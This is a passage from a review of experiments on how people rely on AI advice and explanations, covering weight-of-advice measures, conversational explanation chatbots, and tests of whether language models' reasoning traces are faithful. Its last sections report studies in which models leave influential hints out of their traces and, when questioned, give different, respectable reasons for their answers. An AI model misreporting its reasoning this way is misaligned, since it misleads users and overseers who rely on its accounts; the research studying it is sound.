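If a buyer first estimates 300, the AI advises 400 and the buyer settles on 375, the weight is 75 ÷ 100 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the buyer ignored the advice, and 1 means the buyer adopted it completely.

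The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. A buyer who starts at 398, sees advice of 400 and ends at 404 has a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which 69 people made forecasts with advice from AI and from a human expert, therefore left out cases where the gap was below five units. It also set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which makes people who moved away from the advice look as if they ignored it. For one of the AI advisers, this method gave a weight of 0.41, while a statistical model of the forecasts gave 0.55. Weights from different studies are hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way.

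Like the switch fraction for yes-or-no answers, the weight of advice measures reliance, not accuracy. If the true price is 350, the buyer's final estimate of 375 is better than both the initial 300 and the AI's 400. If the true price is 310, the advice made the buyer's estimate worse. Researchers also can't measure overreliance by counting the wrong recommendations people accept, because nearly every predicted price is wrong by some amount. They have to compare the size of the errors instead.

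Partial reliance can also be an advantage. When a person and an AI err in opposite directions, an answer between the two can be more accurate than either. This can't happen on a single yes-or-no question because there is no answer in between.

### Experiments with explained numbers

The main pooled evidence on explanations doesn't cover these tasks. Haag found a very small average benefit in studies where people chose between fixed answers. He excluded 37 reports because they had no outcome he could score as correct or incorrect. Some of these may have lacked any objective measure of performance, so they didn't necessarily all involve graded outputs. But Haag says his results may not apply to continuous or ranking tasks, and suggests that future analyses include estimates on a continuous scale.

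In the apartment experiments in the previous section, people estimated prices, and seeing a model's weights did not improve their estimates. Two newer experiments with house prices had slightly more encouraging results. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw SHAP values, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Each house was described by ten factors, and participants learned the true price after each estimate.

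Over the first 20 houses, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the transformed scale used in the analysis. The improvements with single counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP values (0.10) could be due to chance. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. When participants had to guess the AI's predictions for 20 more houses, those who had seen explanations did no better than the others, so the researchers' claim that the smaller errors show better understanding of the model is doubtful.

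The smaller errors may instead have come from following the AI more closely. In the last part of the experiment, people could give their own estimate or let the AI decide. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, although this difference disappeared when the screen hid three of the ten factors. Choosing the AI was usually sensible, because people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment used only one AI and did not vary its accuracy, so we can't tell whether intervals would also have made people follow an inaccurate one.

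*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* reports an experiment with ILIV-SHAP, the method for pointing people towards information they have missed. 421 Americans estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The software highlighted a factor if using its information better could add at least 25 cents to a participant's bonus. Basing the threshold on what the user stands to gain is a sensible way to decide how large an effect is worth showing.

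With one of the two AIs in the experiment, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP values made almost no difference (5.88), but adding both SHAP values and highlights increased the reduction to 6.94. The conditions were favourable because this AI could use two factors, out of six, that participants could hardly interpret, since the researchers had disguised them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". With the other AI, which lacked those two factors, the error fell by only 5.31 points when people saw the highlights, compared with an average of 5.96 across all conditions for that AI. Highlighting may therefore do harm when the AI has little to add to what people already know.

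An investment portfolio involves several options and a graded amount for each. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Participants then saw a portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o and could change their own. Half also read a short explanation of how the recommended portfolio balanced return against stability.

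To measure reliance, Choi and colleagues extended the weight of advice to several options. Suppose someone starts with 60 per cent in fund A and 40 in fund B, and the AI recommends 20 in A, 40 in B and 40 in C. The recommended changes are −40, 0 and +40. If the person ends with 30, 60 and 10, the actual changes are −30, +20 and +10. Multiplying the two sets of changes fund by fund and adding the results gives 1,600. Dividing by the sum of the squared recommended changes, 3,200, gives a weight of 0.5. The person moved half as far in the recommended direction as the AI advised, and also put more into fund B, which the AI had not recommended.

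The average weight in the experiment was 0.41, or 0.51 among the 81 per cent of participants who changed their portfolio. GPT-4 Turbo recommended a much riskier portfolio than GPT-4o. To test the effect of the rationale, Choi and colleagues measured how much of that difference appeared in participants' final portfolios. It was 32 per cent without the rationale and 41 per cent with it, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.179). The data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 20 percentage points.

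Even a clear increase would not have meant better decisions, because the right amount of risk depends on the person. The riskier recommendation led people to choose portfolios with higher expected returns and more risk, but there was no detectable difference in return relative to risk.

After deciding, 27 per cent of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 per cent. People with this mistaken belief moved about 14 per cent of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. Some may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify ignoring the advice. The rationale could not correct the mistake directly, because it described the recommended portfolio without comparing it to the participant's own. An explanation that compared the two could have shown the difference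 in return and risk, but the experiment did not test one.

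## Whether questioning the system in ordinary language helps

People in the pension experiment could not ask how the AI's portfolio compared with their own. A chatbot could let them ask that, let a house buyer choose the comparison ("why does this cost more than the one around the corner?"), or let a loan officer ask about one factor without reading about all eleven.

Questioning a system in ordinary language is closer to how people explain things to each other. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a kind of conversation, in which a good answer has to be relevant to the question as well as true. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) repeats four properties of human explanations from his 2019 review. They are contrastive ("why this and not that?"), selected (a few causes out of many), interactive and causal. A chart of feature attributions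 makes one fixed comparison and looks the same to every reader.

*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) describes staff who needed to ask more. In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to offer. Caseworkers saw a list of ten factors that had influenced the assessment, such as the jobseeker's city and time out of work, but not how each had affected it. One caseworker said that staff sometimes couldn't tell what had been decisive when the answer was no.

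### What a follow-up question can and cannot fix

A follow-up question lets a user examine only the part of a complex model that matters for one decision. For example, the officer who saw two equal bars for debt and a missed payment could not tell whether the applicant would still fail without the missed payment. If she can ask that, software can change that factor, rerun the model and report the result. She gets the right answer for this applicant without looking at the other 54 pairs of factors.

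But she has to think of the question. If the model relies mainly on the applicant's postcode and she doesn't suspect this, she may ask only about debt and income and get accurate answers that miss the main reason. Asking "why?" avoids this problem, but then the software has to run a method such as SHAP. If the method picks out the wrong factor, the answer will be wrong, however clearly it is worded. Even if the answer accurately describes the model's reasons, she still has to judge whether the recommendation is right.

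Short answers can also mislead through what they leave out. Someone who says "he may not repay, because his debts are high" leaves the listener to assume that higher debts make repayment less likely. Berman found that people often explain judgements this way, and developed a method that produces such arguments from generalised linear models (which add up weighted factors and convert the total into, for example, a probability). The method ensures that the listener's assumption is true of the model. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. The method works because each factor pushes the model's output in a consistent direction. If debt counted only when the applicant had also missed a payment, the listener's assumption would be wrong for everyone who had always paid on time.

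### From a typed question to a computed answer

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, present a chatbot that answers questions about models that classify cases in a table, such as patients or loan applicants. In one of their examples, the model predicts diabetes. The system works in four steps:

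1. The user types a question, here what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher.
2. A language model translates the question into a formal query made up of fixed operations. This query would select the patients over 30 (`filter`), get the model's outputs (`predict`), add 10 to their body mass index (`change`) and get the outputs again. The software allows only valid queries.
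3. The software runs the query on the patient records and the diabetes model.
4. It puts the results into a prepared sentence. The reply is that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of these patients, and for 69.9 per cent with the higher body mass index.

The user then asks how important body mass index is for the same group. The system keeps track of the group and replies that this factor has an average rank of 2.86 out of eight. In response to a further question, it names the two most important factors, glucose and family history.

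The language model only translates the question, so it cannot make up figures. If it mistranslates, the user can get a correct answer to the wrong question. The best version translated 64 to 77 per cent of test questions exactly, depending on the dataset, but only 24 to 51 per cent of those whose structure was new to it. It used T5, a small, old language model, and current ones should do much better. The replies state which patients and change they refer to, so an attentive user can notice a misunderstanding.

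"Why" questions are harder for the system to answer than "what if" questions. To answer them, it runs several explanation methods and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour, so the user doesn't have to choose between conflicting charts. However, the experiment with bail rules showed that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly and still attribute them to the wrong factors. The "what if" answers show exactly how the model's prediction would change, but a 10-point rise in body mass index might affect a real patient quite differently.

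The system can also report where the model tends to be wrong. In the example, it finds a group of 53 patients, defined by their test results, for whom the model was wrong 62 per cent of the time. This is probably the most useful answer in the conversation for a doctor, because it shows her which recommendations to check.

Slack and colleagues compared the chatbot with a dashboard, a screen that gives similar information through menus and charts. Of the healthcare workers who tried both, 82 per cent found the chatbot easier and 73 per cent said they would be more likely to use it. Among graduate students in machine learning, 85 per cent found it easier, but only 54 per cent said they would be more likely to use it. Slack and colleagues also report that people were more effective with the chatbot at answering questions about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular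 patient. Participants did not have to judge whether a patient had diabetes, so the study does not show that the chatbot improves decisions.

### When a language model writes the answer

Prepared sentences can sound stiff, and a language model can write more natural ones. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the output of explanation tools and told it to answer users' questions from that output alone. Nine experts and eleven lay people then rated its answers and prepared ones from 1 to 5.

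Experts and lay people both preferred the language model's answers to the prepared ones overall. Experts rated them as more useful (4.2 against 2.9) but less factually correct (3.8 against 4.5), while lay people saw no significant difference in correctness. The results were worst for feature attributions, where experts' average correctness rating was 2.35, against 4.55 for the prepared answers. To help lay users, the system flipped the direction of its charts to match the prediction. The prompt explained what each direction meant, but the language model sometimes used default assumptions instead, such as that blue bars are negative. When the material was already text, experts found the language model's answers as accurate as the prepared ones.

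With so few raters, the exact figures are unreliable, and even the experts hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Still, a reversed sign is a serious error, and a lay reader is unlikely to notice it in a fluent sentence. Showing the computed numbers next to the text would at least let the reader compare the two.

A chatbot that cannot run the model is riskier. If the officer asks it whether the applicant would pass without the missed payment, it can only guess from what lenders usually do. The guess may sound sensible and even be right, but she cannot learn from it what this model would do.

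### Choosing between three networks

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, avoided the problem of unreliable chatbots by using human experts. They showed 120 people five photographs that three image-recognition networks had labelled identically. With each label was an explanation marking the parts of the photograph the network had relied on. The networks were right 84, 72 and 57 per cent of the time in standard tests, and participants had to pick the one that would do best on new photographs. Because the labels were the same, they had to use the explanations. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, for example, the best network had relied on the cat's head and body, while another had relied partly on the background.

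All participants did the task twice. In between, half chatted for about 15 minutes on average with a human expert they thought was an AI system. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanation on their own.

| Explanation method | Correct choices before and after talking | Correct choices before and after reading |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| Grad-CAM (a heatmap) | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |

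Conversation clearly helped, and people who talked to an expert also reported greater understanding and trust. But the back-and-forth itself may not have been the reason. Many of the 397 questions they asked were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is. Participants who only read had no source for this information, and a short tutorial might have helped them as much as a conversation.

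The researchers also chose photographs for which the better networks had more sensible explanations, to test whether people could use informative explanations. In ordinary use, a poor network can have a more convincing heatmap than an accurate one, and someone who has learned to pick the most sensible-looking heatmap would then choose badly. With Grad-CAM, people were already right 82 per cent of the time before the conversation, although they rated their understanding of the method only slightly above the middle of the scale.

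Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 60 people and replaced the expert with a chatbot. They had trained the chatbot on artificial conversations, filtered to remove statements that seemed false. Averaged over four explanation methods, correct choices rose from 46 to 67 per cent among people who used this chatbot, from 46 to 54 per cent among those who used an untrained version, and from 45 to 47 per cent among those who read alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the pattern matches the earlier study.

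This chatbot could discuss the explanation on the screen but couldn't run the networks. Some people asked how a network would label an animal if part of it were hidden, which nobody can reliably answer without running the network on the altered image. Raters judged about one in six of the chatbot's sampled answers factually wrong. Users' trust in the explanation methods still rose by 0.65 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

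### Ten loan applications

These studies tested whether people understood a model or could choose between models. The loan experiment by He and colleagues, described earlier as an example of deciding twice, tested whether conversation improves individual decisions. Each of its 306 participants judged ten applications with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation:

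- a curve showing how one factor affects the output in general
- SHAP values
- the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation
- a form for trying out different values
- the path through a decision tree

A third group could get the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. For a fourth group, the script also referred to the three factors each person had named as most important in their first decision. If someone had named income, for instance, the chatbot might offer to show how income affected the model. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4, now an old model. This chatbot selected an explanation tool and put the tool's output into words.

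The table uses two measures introduced earlier, relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice).

| Support | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
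| Scripted chatbot using the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. This happened significantly more often with the language-model chatbot than with the dashboard. Only the scripted chatbot clearly made people more likely to adopt right advice than the recommendation alone did, and that result missed the stricter of the study's two significance thresholds. Differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.059), and every group would have done better by accepting all ten recommendations.

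The self-reliance figures come from few decisions. The AI was wrong on only three applications, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer. The researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up to their preregistered plan, which makes comparisons with it somewhat less reliable. But the drop from 57 per cent to between 11 and 29 per cent is large and appears in all four groups with explanations.

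The tests that He and colleagues ran don't support their abstract's claim that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI, and more trust in it, than the dashboard did. People's ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots. The groups differed on only one of three trust scales, which measured how understandable and predictable people found the system. On that scale, people who used the dashboard or either scripted chatbot gave higher ratings than people who saw the recommendation alone, but the chatbot ratings were not significantly higher than the dashboard ratings.

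The study also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three factors that people said had mattered most to their decision with the factors that SHAP ranked highest for the AI. The language-model group did worst. The measure is imperfect because someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with its reasons would also score low. Still, the result suggests that an hour with the most flexible chatbot did not bring people's reasons closer to the AI's, even though their final answers usually matched.

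People using the language-model chatbot took 40 minutes longer over ten cases than people given only the recommendation. At about 4 minutes a case, that would add 2 hours and 40 minutes to the loan officer's forty files. Some of the extra time was probably spent learning the interface or waiting, since each case needed about 13 calls to the language model. Chatbot users also had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each case. Even if a faster system halved the extra time, a bank would want accuracy to improve by more than one percentage point.

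### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people believe they understood the AI better than they did. They call this an illusion of explanatory depth, a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002. Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. Most rated themselves highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the device worked. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI, where people overestimate how well they understand a model simply because they were given an explanation.

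A conversation might strengthen this illusion. If the officer asks four questions and gets fluent answers, she may feel that she has examined the recommendation thoroughly, even if none of the answers helps her judge whether it is right. Because she chose the questions, she has little reason to suspect that she missed an important one.

The loan experiment gives only indirect support for this account. People who reported more understanding and trust also over-relied more on the AI, but people who are trusting by nature could score high on all of these measures. Stronger evidence comes from the language-model group, who found the explanations about as complete, clear and useful as the other groups did, even though their reasons matched the AI's least. In a direct test, people would rate their understanding, predict the model's output for new applicants, and then rate their understanding again.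 If the illusion were responsible, ratings should fall after the predictions, and people should then follow fewer wrong recommendations.

Fluent writing could have the same effect without any conversation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people could only read the explanations, but they still followed the AI more. Their agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as their agreement with right ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. Some of the harm from the language-model chatbot may therefore have come from its fluent writing.

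Two newer papers describe experiments that could help to separate these possibilities, though neither abstract reports results. Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, expected dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, were more wary. They proposed that conversation makes a system seem more human, which affects whether people think it is trying to help or to persuade them. Their experiment has 100 people judge whether hotel reviews are fake.

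People's opinions of a chatbot are not a good substitute for such results. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a study in which 30 healthcare professionals said that conversation gave them a clearer understanding of a model's assessments. It also mentions a study of 223 dermatologists in which the trust they reported accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

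### Evidence for and against each option

Miller thinks the problem starts with the recommendation itself. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. He thinks current explainable AI behaves like Bluster, because even its answer to "why not the other option?" is an argument for the recommendation and never includes reasons the other option might be right.

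He proposes "evaluative AI", which behaves like Prudence. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system narrows these to three without saying which is most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the other two the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

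Miller bases the idea on research into how experts decide. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. A system that supplies such evidence could make this easier. Miller intends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider, so it would suit a difficult diagnosis better than the officer's forty files. He also acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

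Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from six factors. For each factor, the system calculated a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more common the observed value is under one hypothesis than under the alternatives:

weight of evidence = log [ P(value | hypothesis) ÷ P(value | other hypotheses) ].

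Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Being new then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price, and the system adds up the weights of all the factors.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. The third, which tested evaluative AI, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. Le and colleagues still measured how often answers in the last two groups matched the model's recommendation.

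| What people saw | Matched the model when it was wrong | Differed from the model when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures how well people's stated confidence fits their results, and lower is better. People with evidence on all three prices had a significantly better score than the other groups and took no longer. The improvement was small, though. Someone who was always 50 per cent confident would score 0.25, which is better than any group's average.

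The result also depends on how often the model was wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow the model less. People who saw evidence on all three prices agreed with the model less often than the group that saw recommendations, by 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and 6.6 when it was right. If these differences held for a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, people who saw the evidence would lose about 5.3 correct answers in every 100 cases (0.8 × 6.6) and avoid about 4.1 of the model's errors (0.2 × 20.6). They would not get all 4.1 right, because they would still have to choose between the other two prices. With a fairly accurate model, evaluative AI could therefore lower accuracy in this task.

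Hiding the recommendation doesn't completely remove it, because a person who adds up the evidence for each price and picks the highest total will usually arrive at the model's prediction. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers, and those with evidence on all three prices used it more than the others did. This helped them notice when two prices were almost equally well supported. But for one house whose price was actually high, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone in that group chose medium.

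The scripted chatbot that used people's own reasons in the loan experiment was another test of evaluative AI. It did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the ordinary script. This is weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because the AI's recommendation stayed visible and the chatbot mostly related people's reasons to the model. Unlike Prudence, it did not set out the case for and against each decision.

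## Whether a model's own words show how it reached its answer

The chatbots in the previous section described other models, and separate software could compute the facts they reported. When the adviser is a language model, the recommendation and the explanation come from the same system. If the bank gives an applicant's file to a language model, the loan officer may see three texts that look like the model's reasons.

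A reasoning trace is text the model writes before its answer. A language model generates each piece of text based on everything already written, so the trace can affect the recommendation. The trace is faithful if the recommendation depends on the steps as written and no major influence is left out.

A rationale comes after the answer, so it can't have helped produce it. For example, a model might return "reject" and then add "because debt is too high for this income". The rationale is faithful if it names the factors that led to the answer, so that changing those factors would have changed the answer.

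The officer can also ask the model later whether, for example, the postcode mattered. The model then generates new text, and may infer a likely reason from the conversation, as an outside reader would. The reply is faithful if it matches what happens when someone changes the postcode and runs the model again.

Models do badly when researchers check replies of this last kind. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* describes experiments in which language models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually made one too small to change the answer. These errors are like telling an applicant whom the bank would accept at £45,000 that £100,000 would be enough, or that £31,000 would.

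### Adding a hint

The standard test of a reasoning trace adds something to the question that should not affect the answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then repeat the question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, B, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

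*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, though both are now old models.

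Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The five types that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. They acknowledged hints that suggested cheating more often than social ones. The rate was 79.4 per cent for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission, 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

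These percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and count the mentions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 score, and Young thinks his more explicit hints are part of the reason. For the professor hint, he got 97.3 per cent when he counted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes", which a model might write while restating the question. He got 53.9 per cent when he counted only traces whose reasoning relied on the hint.

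Some traces may not mention the hint because it didn't affect the answer. A model's answer can change whenever the wording of a question changes, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. This matters most for the claim about an earlier answer. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed when that claim was added, so its low disclosure rate is the least certain.

Young found a larger gap between the trace and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes the models as suppressing the information, but a final answer may omit it, along with most of the working, because it is only meant to give the result. Either way, if the officer reads only the final answer, she will usually miss an influence that the trace would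 have shown her.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a lower figure for 11 models tested in December 2025, whose reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes in 99.4 per cent of cases. Mehta concludes that models see influential information and choose not to report it.

Neither number supports that conclusion well. The 20.7 per cent covers every trial with a hint, including those where the hint did not affect the answer, and a trace that omits such a hint is not unfaithful. The follow-up question indicated what to look for, and the model could find the hint by processing the question again, so a "yes" does not show that the hint affected its first answer.

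Mehta also tried to make the models more open. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 per cent, but their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they also seemed to report hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that had none. Some of these false reports may be an artefact, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and could have counted a response stating that the question contained no hints as reporting one.

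### Altering the trace

Besides using the hint test to look for influences missing from the trace, researchers can test whether the trace itself affects the answer. They cut it short, insert a mistake or replace part of it, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same after every change, it did not depend on the trace. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect of altering the trace varied widely between tasks.

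Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into the reasoning traces of three models. They used 50 requests with predictable answers. For example, when asked to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models nearly always included Einstein. The inserted sentence gave a reason to leave him out. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others were absurd, such as a hatred of humans.

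| Model | Expected item still listed, absurd reason | Expected item still listed, mild reason | Reason disclosed later, absurd | Reason disclosed later, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared more than 99 per cent of the time, so the trace clearly affected the answer. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave a different, respectable reason, such as saying that they had wanted to cover a range of scientific fields (last two columns).

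The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report a follow-up for all 30,000 altered responses, which would include those that still listed the expected item and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6 per cent of cases with a mild reason. If none of those responses counted as disclosure, its disclosure rate among the rest would be about 63 per cent, not 35. For absurd reasons, the same correction raises its rate only from 5 to 7 per cent, so the main finding still holds there.

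In this experiment, the trace was a better guide to the cause of the answer than the model's later explanation. An officer who wants to know why a language model rejected an applicant should therefore look at the original trace before asking the model to explain itself, but she often can't get it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the traces.

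### Which steps matter

Even a trace that affects the answer may not show a reader which of its steps were responsible. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for mathematics problems. They stopped a model before and after each step and let it finish 50 times from each point. The importance of a step is then

importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before the step).

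In two steps of one geometry problem, the model suggested that it might have made an error and checked its work. The steps looked almost identical, but one had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of steps met this threshold. They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. The best model did far better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

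Training the judges on this task helped, mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5 per cent, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in traces with right answers. Traces with wrong answers may have been easier to judge because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer. All the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. Most of these results also come from traces by a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model.

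A score of zero also doesn't mean that a step was unnecessary. If a model always adds two numbers correctly, stopping it just before the addition makes no difference, because it will do the addition when it continues. The answer still depends on that step. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which weakens their suggestion that stronger models have effectively solved many problems before they start writing. They base that suggestion on how likely the model is, from the first step, to end with the right answer, but this probability would also be high for a model that reliably works out the answer in its trace.

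### Right answers from invalid steps

People may also assume that a right answer comes with sound reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with artificial school mathematics problems, using a program that has each problem's full structure. The program checks that each step in the model's written reasoning, or trace, uses only quantities already defined, takes the inputs that the problem prescribes and gets the arithmetic right. It also checks that the trace ends with the requested quantity. A step can therefore be invalid even if its result is correct. For example, if a problem has 21 manatees and 21 glands, a trace that uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total.

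The researchers trained a small model, about the size of the original GPT-2, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, about half of the invalid traces behind correct answers had visible faults, mostly text the program could not parse. The other half contained no arithmetic mistakes or undefined quantities, and a reader could find their faults only by comparing each step with the original problem.

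The design of the problems probably explains part of the 31.6 per cent. All the arithmetic wraps around at 23, like hours on a clock, so there are only 23 possible answers and a wrong step can easily still lead to the right answer. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent. Such coincidences are less likely in ordinary calculations with large numbers, but more likely in yes-or-no decisions. An officer who sees a correct "reject" therefore has little reason to assume that the steps before it were sound.

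Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which roughly the first tenth was scrambled. Accuracy on the longest problems was 60.1 per cent, about the same as with clean traces, although none of the traces the model produced passed the check. They were bound to fail because they began with a scrambled block, but the result shows that text can help a model without making sense to a reader.

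Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that their experiments did not measure faithfulness. They also warn against applying the percentages to leading systems, because the models they tested were tiny by current standards and learned only these artificial problems. They accept that monitoring imperfect traces can still be useful.

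### When the model needs the written steps

The same experiments also contain evidence that written traces helped the model reach answers it could not reach without them. On problems of 20 operations, the model trained on valid traces was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a model trained to answer without a trace.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a language model needs to write out intermediate steps to solve some problems. The model sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation before it has to write something. Some problems need more steps as they get larger, and each step depends on the result of the one before. By writing down intermediate results and processing them again, the model can keep calculating for as long as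 the problem requires. In an idealised version of such a model, *n* written steps are enough to carry out any computation that takes *n* steps.

If a task needs more sequential work than a model's layers can do, the model has to write the intermediate results somewhere in its text. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. This helps to explain the poor results in hint tests, which examine traces where they are likely to be least informative. A model can copy the answer that a professor is said to favour without writing out any calculation, so it can follow the hint and leave it out of the trace.

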